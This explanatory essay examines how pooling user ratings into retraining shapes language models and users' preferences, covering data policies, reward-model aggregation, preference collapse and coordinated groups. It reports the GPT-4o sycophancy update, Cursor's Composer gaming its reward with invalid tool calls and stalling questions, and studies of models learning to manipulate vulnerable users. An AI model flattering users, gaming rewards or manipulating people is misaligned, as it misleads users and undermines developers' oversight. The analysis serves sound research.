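# Pooled user feedback and performative power: how retraining a language model on everyone's signals acts on a population

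## How does feedback from millions of users reach a language model?

A language model is a program that predicts text. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing and then, in a stage called post-training, train it to answer questions and follow instructions. The resulting products, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, are called assistants. Post-training depends on people's judgements of which answers are good. Developers have long paid annotators for these judgements. Increasingly, they also use the reactions of ordinary users, who press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under an answer, choose between two drafts, or write back to complain.

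A developer pools feedback by combining such ratings, comparisons and other signals from many users into one training set for a model they all use. Retraining means fitting a new version of the model to data collected while earlier versions were in use. Pooling and retraining form a loop in which people react to the current version, the developer retrains on their reactions, and the next version goes out to the same people. By then, some of them may have picked up habits, opinions or tastes from the previous version, and their next reactions will carry these back into the training set.

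The loop might change the preference distribution, meaning which preferences people in a population hold and what share of people holds each. If 60 percent of users like short answers and 40 percent like long ones, that split is the distribution. Homogenization is a fall in the variety of preferences, beliefs or expression across a population. In this example, it would occur if 95 percent of the same users came to like short answers after two years with an assistant that answers briefly. Individual capture occurs when a system uses what it knows about a particular person to move that person's preferences to suit its own objective. An assistant might infer from a conversation that a man is lonely, and coax him into preferring its company to his friends' because he then rates it more highly. Homogenization can happen without targeting anyone, and a system could capture a few thousand people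 without visibly changing the distribution.

### The path of one rating

Suppose a woman asks ChatGPT whether she should quit her job and open a bakery. The answer is warm and encouraging, and she presses thumbs-up. Her click carries a single bit of information, but OpenAI may train on the entire conversation around it, according to the company's *How your data is used to improve model performance*.

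Providers clean such records before using them. Anthropic removes the link to the user's ID and filters or obscures sensitive data, according to its help page *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* The *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* describes how Google's human reviewers read a subset of chats, mark poor, inaccurate or harmful answers, and suggest better ones for the model to learn from. Google's pool therefore includes reviewers' opinions of conversations, which may differ from the users' own.

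The developer adds the cleaned record to a large batch of others, and often fits a reward model to human judgements of this kind. A reward model scores responses, and those scores become the target for further training. When fitted to thumbs data, it estimates how likely users are to approve of a given answer to a given prompt. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training process that uses such scores. The company starts with a model trained on general text, trains it on examples of ideal responses, and then runs reinforcement learning. In this last stage, the model writes answers to prompts, several reward signals score them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

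A developer can also skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on user ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, did this with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which can learn from individual thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels without comparing two answers to the same prompt. They collected conversations with the latest model, labelled the especially good and bad ones, trained on those labels, and repeated the process with the updated model. Another language model played the users, so the experiment shows how the loop can behave but not how often real users would lead to the same behavior. They also explain that user ratings attract companies because the data are free and user satisfaction is close to what the companies sell.

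Before release, OpenAI tests the candidate model with offline evaluations (fixed sets of test questions), hands-on sessions with expert testers, safety checks and an A/B test. In the A/B test, a small number of users get the new version, and the company compares their behaviour with everyone else's. If the results look good, the new version replaces the old one for all users.

### Why one click does so little and the sum so much

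A simplified training step makes the arithmetic visible. Let $\theta$ stand for the model's parameters, the numbers that fix its behaviour, and let $g_i$ be the push that user $i$'s signal would give them by itself. Training on a batch of $N$ signals with step size $\eta$ gives

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} + \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i .$$

The baker's click has weight $1/N$ in the training step, which is one millionth in a batch of a million signals. If she comes back the next morning, she will usually get the same model because it hasn't been retrained yet. When the new version arrives, she could not identify her click's effect on it.

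Each push is the sum of a part that users share and a part peculiar to the person, $g_i = m + e_i$. If the peculiar parts are independent of one another, their average shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$, so with a million signals it is about a thousandth of its size for one person. The shared part $m$ does not shrink. If people approve of flattering answers only slightly more often than candid ones, the difference would be undetectable in one person's ratings but detectable in a million people's, and training would act on it everywhere. When large groups prefer opposite things, the outcome depends on how their feedback is aggregated as well as on this average. Real training takes many steps and a model can respond differently in different contexts, so an unusual conversation may affect similar conversations more than the formula suggests.

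A video or music recommender typically stores a reaction first in the user's own profile, whereas a language model's training puts it into parameters that everybody shares. The recommender's ranking system reads that profile whenever the user asks for more, so someone who skips three cooking videos may see fewer of them within minutes, without anyone else's feed needing to change. Recommender companies also retrain on everyone's behaviour, and Williams and colleagues call repeated deployment and retraining standard practice in that industry. Assistants have begun to acquire profiles of a sort through memory and other forms of personalization, which gives different users different responses based on context, memory or user-specific parameters.

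*UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, late 2026) is a research system that uses each person's feedback to adjust only the answers that person receives. It records how a model's internal activity changes between its first answer and its answer after the user asks for a revision. It averages that change over one user's sessions and adds the result to the model's activity when the same user asks something new, leaving the parameters unchanged. In tests with 40 simulated users, a judging model playing those users preferred the adjusted answers on topics absent from the earlier sessions. The average keeps what is constant in one person, but if it were taken over everyone's sessions, the same mathematics would keep what people have in common and produce a very different assistant.

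### Whose conversations go in

By autumn 2026, most major chatbots trained on consumer conversations by default, Barrett (2026) reported in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images*. James (2026), in *How to stop AI companies from training on your data*, lists ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, xAI's Grok and Meta AI among the products that collect conversations to improve their responses. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) compares 28 policy documents from six US developers that by some estimates hold nearly 90 percent of the American chatbot market, and finds that all six train on chats by default. For Amazon, this finding is based on a notice in the chat window, because the company's written policies do not mention training on chats.

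Anthropic was the last company to change its policy to allow training on consumer chats. *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, from IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, dates the change to September 2025. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presents it as a choice. New users set their preference when they sign up, and existing users had until 8 October 2025 to decide. Anthropic keeps chats for five years if users agree to training and for 30 days if they decline.

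| Company and assistant | Training on consumer chats | How a user can refuse | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT | Yes, unless the user opts out | Account setting or privacy portal; temporary chats | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, Claude | Yes, if the user's setting allows it | Privacy setting; incognito chats | Anthropic; Anthropic |
| Google, Gemini | Yes, while "Keep Activity" is on | Switch the setting off; temporary chats | Google |
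| Microsoft, Copilot | Yes (policy of May 2025) | Opt-out available | *User Privacy and Large Language Models* |
| Meta, Meta AI | Yes (policy of May 2025) | No clear route | *User Privacy and Large Language Models* |
| Amazon, Nova | Yes, going by the notice in the chat window | Not specified | *User Privacy and Large Language Models* |

Ratings are an exception to these opt-outs. If a ChatGPT user who has opted out rates an answer with a thumbs up or down, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation. When a Gemini user with "Keep Activity" off submits feedback, Google collects it along with up to 24 hours of preceding chats. Anthropic stores the entire conversation associated with a rating for up to five years. Business customers are mostly outside the pool: OpenAI excludes their data unless they opt in, and Anthropic left its commercial services out of the 2025 change. The pool therefore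 overrepresents consumers who didn't change a setting and people who felt strongly enough about an answer to rate it.

Removing the link between a training record and a user's account protects privacy. It also prevents the developer from using what the model learns from that record to tailor its responses to that particular user. Anthropic says the purpose is to make Claude better "for everyone", which also fairly describes how the training works. The text of a conversation can still reveal a good deal about what sort of person wrote it.

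### How often the models change

The data-use pages of OpenAI and Anthropic cover permission to train but give no timetable. The best public figure for a general assistant comes from OpenAI, which made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after its launch in May 2024. That is consistent with *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025), which says that most providers release a new model every few months. A speaker at the 2026 AI Engineer conference described a range of options, from a single batch to a daily batch to a system that updates itself after each request, and said many enterprises were still using a single batch. OpenAI had trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data a year before *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) appeared, so that paper overstates the case when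 it describes the experience models gather in deployment as entirely unused under the prevailing approach.

At least one company, the code editor maker Cursor, has used feedback from its users to update a model within hours. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts or ignores. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, and releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next training step took 1.5 to 2 hours. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain the reward with a simple version: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for making no suggestion. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, a suggestion earns on average $0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$, so the model earns the most by making suggestions only when $p$ exceeds one quarter. The model estimates $p$ from everyone whose code looked similar, and the current programmer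 may be far pickier.

The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28 percent higher. If both are relative changes on the same traffic, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1 percent ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$), so most of the gain came from showing programmers fewer suggestions that they would have rejected.

Cursor later applied the method to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that they could ship a new version as often as every five hours, each built from billions of tokens (word fragments) of user interaction. In A/B tests, the model's edits survived in users' code 2.28 percent more often, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 percent. They also report two failures. At first the team discarded every example in which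 Composer had issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Composer then learned to issue invalid commands when it was likely to fail at a task, because discarded examples brought no penalty. This failure is the more instructive of the two because it came from filtering the data, which looks like a routine step. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since the reward did not penalize it for code it had not written. The team caught both problems and changed the reward.

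Cursor's later model, described in *Grok 4.5*, was trained jointly with SpaceXAI on trillions of tokens of similar records. The five-hour cycle is documented only for Composer. Coding also suits fast retraining because users soon find out whether code works, whereas someone given encouraging advice about a bakery may need a year to find out whether the advice was good.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

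OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong with a GPT-4o update within a week of withdrawing it, and they show in some detail how the pipeline works. The company began rolling out the update on 24 April 2025, and all users had it by the next day. The model had become sycophantic, flattering people, endorsing their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive decisions.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably added to the problem because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

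That can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose training adds up two signals, a primary one with weight $w_p$ and user ratings with weight $w_u$. In this invented example, a flattering answer scores 0.2 lower than a candid one on the primary signal and 0.3 higher on user ratings. Training favours candour as long as $0.3\,w_u < 0.2\,w_p$, or when the ratings have less than two thirds of the primary signal's weight. Above that ratio, it favours flattery wherever those scores hold. A modest change in weighting can therefore reverse which answer training favours, though neither of OpenAI's accounts gives the real weights.

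OpenAI's checks did not stop the release. The offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used for release decisions measured sycophancy. In the A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the users' response. The A/B test relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. It was unlikely to reveal a problem with the new reward signal, because both largely measured whether users liked the responses. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

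By Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the problem's worst effects. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The episode is good evidence that a shared training change can alter what a whole user base receives within two days. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the thumbs data, since OpenAI described a combination of changes and, in its two accounts, reported no test that removed the ratings and kept the rest. The evidence also covers only the change in the model, because nobody measured whether a few days of flattery changed what users wanted afterwards.

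OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, to let such concerns block a launch even when A/B test results look good, and to give long-term satisfaction more weight. It also said it would let users choose among several default personalities. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and OpenAI wrote that for so many people "a single default can't capture every preference".

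## Whose preferences win when feedback is pooled?

When users disagree about what a good answer looks like, a shared assistant will suit some of them better than others. Which users it suits depends partly on the formula used in the reward model, which usually comes from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry on ranking things by comparing them two at a time.

### From comparisons to scores

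The Bradley-Terry model gives each response $a$ a score $r(a)$ and turns the gap between two scores into the probability that a person will prefer one response to the other:

$$\Pr(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}}$$

When two responses have equal scores, each wins half the time. A response that leads by 1 point wins 73 percent of comparisons, and one that leads by 2 wins 88 percent. Developers use the formula in reverse by collecting people's choices and searching for the scores that would have made those choices most likely. A neural network produces the scores, so it can also score responses that nobody has compared. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes reward models of this type behind the AI characters that Meta offers on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger.

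The formula can represent people who waver, but not two groups with fixed, opposite preferences. Suppose short answers win 60 percent of their comparisons with long ones. The fitted gap is $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$ whether everyone leans slightly towards short answers, or 60 percent of users always want short answers and 40 percent always want long ones. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that the formula treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as errors in measuring one shared opinion.

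### Why the compromise answer wins

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) explains what the scores mean when people differ. It uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's feedback but that the reward model does not receive, such as a user's income or identity. It proves that when there is hidden context, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by Borda count, which is the average probability that a response wins against the alternatives. This is equivalent to a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda championed in the 18th century.

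When the woman asks whether to quit her job and open a bakery, the assistant could write a blunt warning (A), a tactful warning (B) or pure praise (C). In this invented population, 60 percent of users rank A over B over C. The other 40 percent can't stand bluntness, so they rank B over C over A.

| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
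| A, blunt warning | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| B, tactful warning | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| C, pure praise | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

Sixty percent of users prefer A to every rival, but training favours B because B has the higher average score.

The proof by Halpern and colleagues uses the fact that, under the best-fitting scores, each response's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. If the model predicted too few wins for B, raising B's score would improve the fit. A higher score always brings a higher predicted average, so the scores must rank the responses in the same order as their actual averages. In the bakery example, the best-fitting scores are about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C, which predict that 58 percent of users prefer B to A, but only 40 percent do. The prediction is wrong because A wins 60 percent of the time against both a strong rival and a weak one, and no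 position on a single scale can produce that pattern.

It is debatable whether B is a bad outcome. Nobody ranks it last, and a tactful warning is a sensible default. The classic complaint about Borda's rule is that it favours bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. An assistant trained this way would tend to give answers that few people object to, even where most people would prefer something sharper.

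### When the result holds

Siththaranjan and colleagues assume unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any response any score. They also assume a small penalty on large scores, which ensures that a best fit always exists. Real training departs from all of these assumptions, and some of the departures change whose preferences win.

Halpern and colleagues state the theorem for pairs drawn from any mix of responses, but the mix can change which response wins. In the bakery example, B wins only if more than a fifth of the drafts are praise. Below that share, A wins. The assistant itself usually writes the drafts, so a version that flatters more often would give the tactful answer more easy wins, even if nobody's preferences changed. Near-duplicates have a similar effect, since ten paraphrases of C count as ten opponents. One proposed correction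 gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours.

A real reward model also can't set each score separately, because all its scores depend on the same parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem showing that, in simple linear reward models, these shared parameters can lead the fitted model to rank one response above another that every annotator prefers.

Which response wins also depends on how pairs are labelled. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, argue that developers usually have only one person label each pair. They proved that a reward model fitted to such labels gives the top score to any response that wins all its comparisons in the data. But those labels may not reflect the population's preferences. If a different random user labels each pair in the bakery example, A wins both its comparisons with probability $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$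 and B wins both with probability 0.4. In the remaining 24 percent of cases, the labels form a cycle in which each response wins once, so all three get the same score.

Other developers collect several labels per pair and keep only the majority's choice. Fitting a reward model to those choices produces the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many pairwise contests they win. A wins two, B wins one and C wins none, so A gets the top score. The prospective bakery owner would therefore get a blunt or a tactful answer depending on whether the developer tallied the votes before fitting the model.

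### What comparisons leave out

A comparison records which answer a person prefers but not how much she cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of an assistant that advises school pupils on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on users' feedback makes the assistant mention the grant less, which spares the majority a small annoyance but may deprive a poorer student of the chance to go to college. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can reliably recover the average benefit to users from comparisons alone, however many it collects.

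Researchers disagree about how much utility this loses in practice. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures the loss as a ratio: the average utility users would get from the best possible model, divided by the average they get from the trained model. In the worst case, the ratio for standard training grows at least in proportion to how reliably people pick the option they value more. For any rule that gets a single comparison from each person, the worst-case ratio is at least about half that large. By contrast, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* finds that standard training comes close to the best possible average when the responses people compared resemble what the model wrote before this training, and that the loss stays moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. These are averages over all users, so the low-income student can still do badly even when the average is good.

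### Who rates, and how often

The reward model counts ratings, and some people supply many more of them than others. If group $k$ makes up a share $n_k$ of users and each member gives $c_k$ ratings, its weight in the training set is

$$w_k = \frac{n_k c_k}{\sum_j n_j c_j}.$$

If the 40 percent who dislike bluntness rate three times as often as everyone else, their weight becomes $1.2/(0.6+1.2)$, or two thirds. A then wins only a third of its comparisons with either rival, and its average drops from 0.6 to 0.33. B's average rises to 0.83. C's rises to 0.33, so A, the favourite of 60 percent of users, ties with C, which nobody put first. Taking a majority vote on each pair no longer makes A the winner, because the people who prefer B now supply most of the data. They do so whenever they rate more than 1.5 times as often as everyone else. Each provider pools only its own users' feedback, so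 the weights can also differ between assistants.

The evidence on who rates answers is weak. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. More than three quarters were aged 18 to 34, and 63 percent were men. The researchers recruited through social media, developer forums and the survey site Prolific, so the figures partly reflect who uses those sites, and they don't measure what share of ordinary users ever press the feedback button. The paper is more useful on the button's design, which encourages quick, individual remarks about performance and discourages discussion among users. Someone who thinks an answer is fine for her but bad for teenagers has no obvious way to express that with a thumbs up or down.

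*Mitigating the Participation Bias by Balancing Extreme Ratings* (2025) models how strong feelings affect who rates by letting the chance of reporting a rating depend on the rating itself. If 2 percent of 800 satisfied users and 10 percent of 200 dissatisfied users rate an answer, the developer receives 16 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down, even though 80 percent of users liked it. The paper looks for estimates that are robust to such distortions, but it assumes that all raters behave alike, so it doesn't address one group giving more feedback than another.

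Developers can reweight the pool if they know what they are correcting for. Nie and colleagues limited any one AI character to 3 percent of the conversations they selected. They also adjusted the sample by region and language to match either actual traffic or preset targets. Someone at Meta had to choose those targets, and the choice affects whose preferences count.

Recent studies disagree about a separate question, how noisy the ratings are. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) finds that most negative feedback follows an unsatisfying answer. Training on the feedback improved a model's results on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, but not on a harder benchmark. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) attribute much of the apparent noise to the grading. They had models revise answers with and without access to the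 user's feedback, partly on synthetic data where the right fix was known. Revisions that used the feedback solved the problem significantly more often, yet language models acting as judges frequently preferred the worse revision. This makes the earlier disappointing results less convincing. But the study tested fixing one user's complaint, which is easier than finding a policy that suits everyone who complained.

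At Meta, Nie and colleagues tried to predict five reactions, including "love" emojis, thumbs-down and written comments. They ended up using only two to select training examples, whether the user kept chatting and whether she gave a thumbs-up. Comparisons by trained annotators remained the main reward, because the team found user signals noisy even after extensive filtering.

### From a modest majority to near-certain output

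How often the assistant gives the highest-scoring response depends on the next stage of training. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes preference collapse, in which a slight preference in the data becomes near-certainty in the output and minority preferences almost disappear. This can happen even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly.

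Suppose 51 percent of people prefer one answer and 49 percent another. The reward model gives the first a lead of only 0.04. A model trained purely to maximize its score will nevertheless give that answer every time, since any other choice scores lower. Developers usually add a penalty for straying from a reference model, the version they had before this stage. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy is

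$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the probability of giving response $y$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the reference model's probability of giving it. The smaller $\beta$ is, the more each small lead counts. If the reference model is equally likely to give either answer, the formula yields these frequencies for the majority's answer:

| People who prefer it | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | No penalty |
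|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 100% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% | 100% |

At $\beta = 0.1$, someone in the 40 percent minority will almost never see the answer she prefers.

The reference model can also distort the result. If it gives the minority's answer 99 percent of the time, a 60 percent majority at $\beta = 1$ raises its own answer only from 1 to about 1.5 percent, so collapse doesn't always favour the majority. Xiao, Li and colleagues checked two small open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and found that the reference model's relative preference between two randomly generated answers was very often close to 0 or 1. They suspect length is one cause, because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and shrinks quickly as the response gets longer. These models are old, and the experiment compared pairs of answers rather than whole opinions, so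 it demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't measure how far current assistants have collapsed.

### Proposed remedies

The same paper proposes matching regularization, which replaces the usual penalty with a reward for variety. Training then maximizes the average of $r(y) - \log \pi(y)$, and the best policy is $\pi(y) \propto e^{r(y)}$. A 60–40 split in the reward model stays 60–40 in the output. The plain version made OPT-1.3B produce gibberish, because most strings of tokens are meaningless and the reward for variety spread probability over them. A revised version applies the reward only to responses that are reasonably likely under the reference model. It reduced the divergence between the assistant's preferences and the reward model's by 29 percent on Llama-2-7B (from 2.23 to 1.57) and by 41 percent on OPT-1.3B (from 1.16 to 0.68).

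Those figures measure the distance to the reward model, which may not reflect users' preferences accurately. With the bakery scores, a language model that matched the reward model perfectly would give B 51 percent of the time, A 38 percent and C 11 percent, even though 60 percent of users put A first and none put C first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues instead train a reward model that gives each response a distribution of scores, which is wider for divisive responses. They tested it on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, but the training data didn't label which was which. The responses explained 0.53 of the variation in scores for the combined data, against 0.89 and 0.77 for the two halves, so the method detected the hidden division. They then ranked responses by the low end of each distribution. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful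 answers, an ordinary reward model ranked the harmful response higher 25 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for the most cautious version. Accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68 to 66 percent.

This is a good result for safety, where one serious objection should often rule out an answer. In matters of taste, the same caution would count against any response that some people dislike. In the bakery example, it would widen B's lead over A.

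Social-choice rules settle disagreements more explicitly. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) starts with an example in which five people choose a colour and Borda's rule picks red, although three of them like blue best. It proposes choosing the response, or random mix of responses, that no alternative would beat in a majority vote. Nash learning from human feedback trains a model towards this target by making it compete against other policies, including earlier versions of itself. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that Nash learning finds a response that beats every rival by majority whenever one exists, and that standard training can miss it. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) aims to represent each group in the model's output in proportion to its size.

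| Rule | Everyone rates equally | The 40% rate three times as often |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Bradley-Terry fit | B scores highest | B scores highest |
| Majority vote on each pair, then fit | A scores highest | B scores highest |
| Nash learning | A every time | B every time |
| Ideal proportional output | A 60%, B 40% | A 33%, B 67% |

Nash learning follows the majority's preference and gives the minority nothing, while proportional output gives each user the other group's favourite much of the time. Which is fairer is a question of values. The difference between the two columns is more worrying, because every rule that favoured A switches to B when participation changes. A developer who adopts a better voting rule but ignores who votes may therefore not improve the outcome much.

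### Small groups that coordinate

All these calculations assume honest ratings, but Borda's rule gives people a reason to lie. The users who want a blunt warning could claim to like praise better than tact, so B would win less often. If a third of them did so (20 percent of all users), B's average would fall to 0.6, equal to A's, and one more liar would put A ahead. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules that give users no reason to lie. Its main example is random dictatorship, which picks one user at random and adopts that person's preferences.

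Twenty percent of a large user base is a lot of people to organize. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, show that a much smaller group can succeed if it picks a narrow target. In their model, a company trains a classifier, a program that assigns labels, on data from a whole population. A share $q$ of that population agrees to add a signal to its data, such as an unusual word, and to attach a label of its choice. The group succeeds when the trained classifier gives that label to inputs carrying the signal. If the signal occurs with frequency $\xi$ in everybody else's data, the success rate $S(q)$ satisfies

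$$S(q) \ge 1 - \frac{1-q}{q}\,\xi .$$

If a group makes up 1 percent of the pool and its signal has a base frequency of 0.1 percent, the bound is $1 - 99 \times 0.001 = 0.901$, so the group succeeds at least 90 percent of the time. In a pool of 100,000 records, its members contribute 1,000 with the signal and everyone else contributes about 99. Even if all 99 carry a different label, the group outnumbers them ten to one. The guarantee is below 100 percent because the signal can take many forms, and the 99 might cluster on a few of them and outnumber the group there.

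The guarantee depends mostly on how rare the signal is. If the signal already appears in 1 percent of other people's data, the same group's guarantee drops to 1 percent. If it appears everywhere, the bound gives no guarantee unless the group exceeds half the population. A single user among a million would need a signal rarer than about one in ten million to get the 90 percent guarantee. The theorem assumes that the company fits the best possible classifier to its data and that members can change their labels. Hardt and colleagues prove weaker versions without these assumptions, and *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) adapts the bound to groups and datasets of limited size. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) extends the analysis to several groups acting at once.

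The theory held up well in a test on almost 30,000 résumés from a freelancing platform. The researchers trained a small language model more than 2,000 times to tag résumés with ten computing skills. When the group could change both the text and the label, it succeeded almost every time with fewer than a hundred altered résumés. When it could change only the text, it needed a few hundred. Better-trained models were easier to influence because they learned the planted pattern more accurately.

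Tagging résumés is very different from holding a conversation, but researchers have also shown that a few users' feedback can change a language model for everyone. The theorem suggests that an assistant would be most vulnerable on rare subjects. A small group would struggle to change how it answers common questions, since millions of other ratings also affect those answers. But if hardly anyone else asks about restaurants in a particular small town, a few dozen coordinated users could supply most of the feedback on them, and the assistant would recommend the group's favourite to the next visitor who asks.

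How much such a group gains depends on what the model's output does in the world. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, connect the theorem to performativity, the influence of a deployed model on the data it is later tested or trained on. They consider sellers on a platform that promotes some offerings. An offering $X$ earns

$$Y = h(X) + b\,f(X) + \text{noise},$$

where $h(X)$ is what it would earn anyway, $f(X)$ is 1 if the platform promotes it and 0 otherwise, and $b$ is the extra revenue from promotion, which measures the strength of performativity here. If the planted signal doesn't affect ordinary sales, the group's average gain is at least $S(q)\,b$. With the 90 percent success rate from the example and a promotion worth $100, each member gains at least $90 on average. If buyers paid ten times less attention to the platform's promotions, the same coordination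 would bring in about $9, and many sellers wouldn't bother.

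## Can a model trained on everyone's feedback still target individuals?

A few dozen coordinated users could change what an assistant recommends in one small town without changing its other answers. It is less clear whether pooled feedback can single out a person in the same way. According to one reassuring argument, it can't, because one user's ratings barely change the parameters and everyone receives the same new version. Retraining could then shift the distribution of preferences across the population, but it couldn't target any particular person.

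A language model trained on everyone's feedback can still treat users differently, because its answers depend on context as well as on the parameters all users share. That context includes the conversation so far and any memory or profile the provider adds. The same model can give a cautious answer to a user who mentions debts and a casual one to a user who mentions a trust fund. Training on everyone's feedback can teach the model how to treat people of a certain kind, and it will then treat a new user of that kind the same way, even one who opted out of training and never rated anything.

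### Why an average can split into individuals

Let $\pi(y \mid c)$ be the probability that the model gives response $y$ in context $c$, and let $r_u(c,y)$ be the reward that user $u$'s feedback would assign to it. Pooled training maximizes the average

$$J(\pi) = \sum_c \Pr(c) \sum_y \pi(y \mid c)\,\bar r(c,y), \qquad \bar r(c,y) = \sum_u \Pr(u \mid c)\, r_u(c,y).$$

A sufficiently flexible model can behave differently in each context. The best policy therefore picks, context by context, the response that scores highest among the users likely to produce that context. If the context identifies the user, $\bar r(c,y)$ is simply that user's own reward, and the maximum becomes

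$$\max_\pi J(\pi) = \sum_u \Pr(u) \sum_c \Pr(c \mid u)\, \max_y r_u(c,y).$$

When the context separates people who reward different things, maximizing the average reward over everybody is the same task as maximizing each person's reward separately. The model doesn't need anyone's name to do this.

Suppose 70 percent of users want response A, a firm recommendation, and 30 percent want response B, a list of pros and cons. Each user is either satisfied (1) or not (0), and how she phrases her question gives some clue to which response she wants.

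| Clue | Best policy | Satisfied, A users | Satisfied, B users | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Always A | 100% | 0% | 0.7 |
| Right 60% of the time | Always A | 100% | 0% | 0.7 |
| Right 90% of the time | Follow the clue | 90% | 90% | 0.9 |
| Always right | Follow the clue | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |

A weak clue does not change which answer is best to give. If the clue is right with probability $q$, giving B when it points to B is better than giving A only if $0.3q > 0.7(1-q)$, so $q$ must exceed 0.7. The smaller the minority, the more accurate the clue has to be. For a group of 2 percent with the same stakes, it would have to be right more than 98 percent of the time.

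A reward model that scores answers without the user's profile also pushes towards uniform behaviour, because A gets the higher score for every user and a policy that follows the profile loses reward. Paid annotators have a similar effect. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it, so it can learn only the tricks that work on annotators in general.

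The penalty for straying from the reference model is a third limit on targeting. Suppose the reference model gives A 95 percent of the time whatever the clue. When a 90 percent clue points to B, the user wants B with probability $0.27/0.34 \approx 0.79$, so B's expected reward is 0.59 higher than A's. With a penalty of $\beta = 1$, the trained model would give B only 9 percent of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, it would give B 95 percent of the time.

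Users usually want this kind of adaptation, and giving someone the list of pros and cons she prefers harms nobody. Adaptation becomes a problem when some people reward answers that are bad for them.

### The experiments with vulnerable users

Williams and colleagues ran the founding experiment on this question, starting with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training. They had another model generate roughly 128,000 opening situations of four types. A user tells a chatbot therapist about a temptation such as gambling or theft, asks for a booking that fails out of the user's sight because of a tool error, wonders whether to try something harmful, or asks about politics. Simulated users scored the replies from 1 to 10. Each round of training used the top-scoring sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up examples and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down examples.

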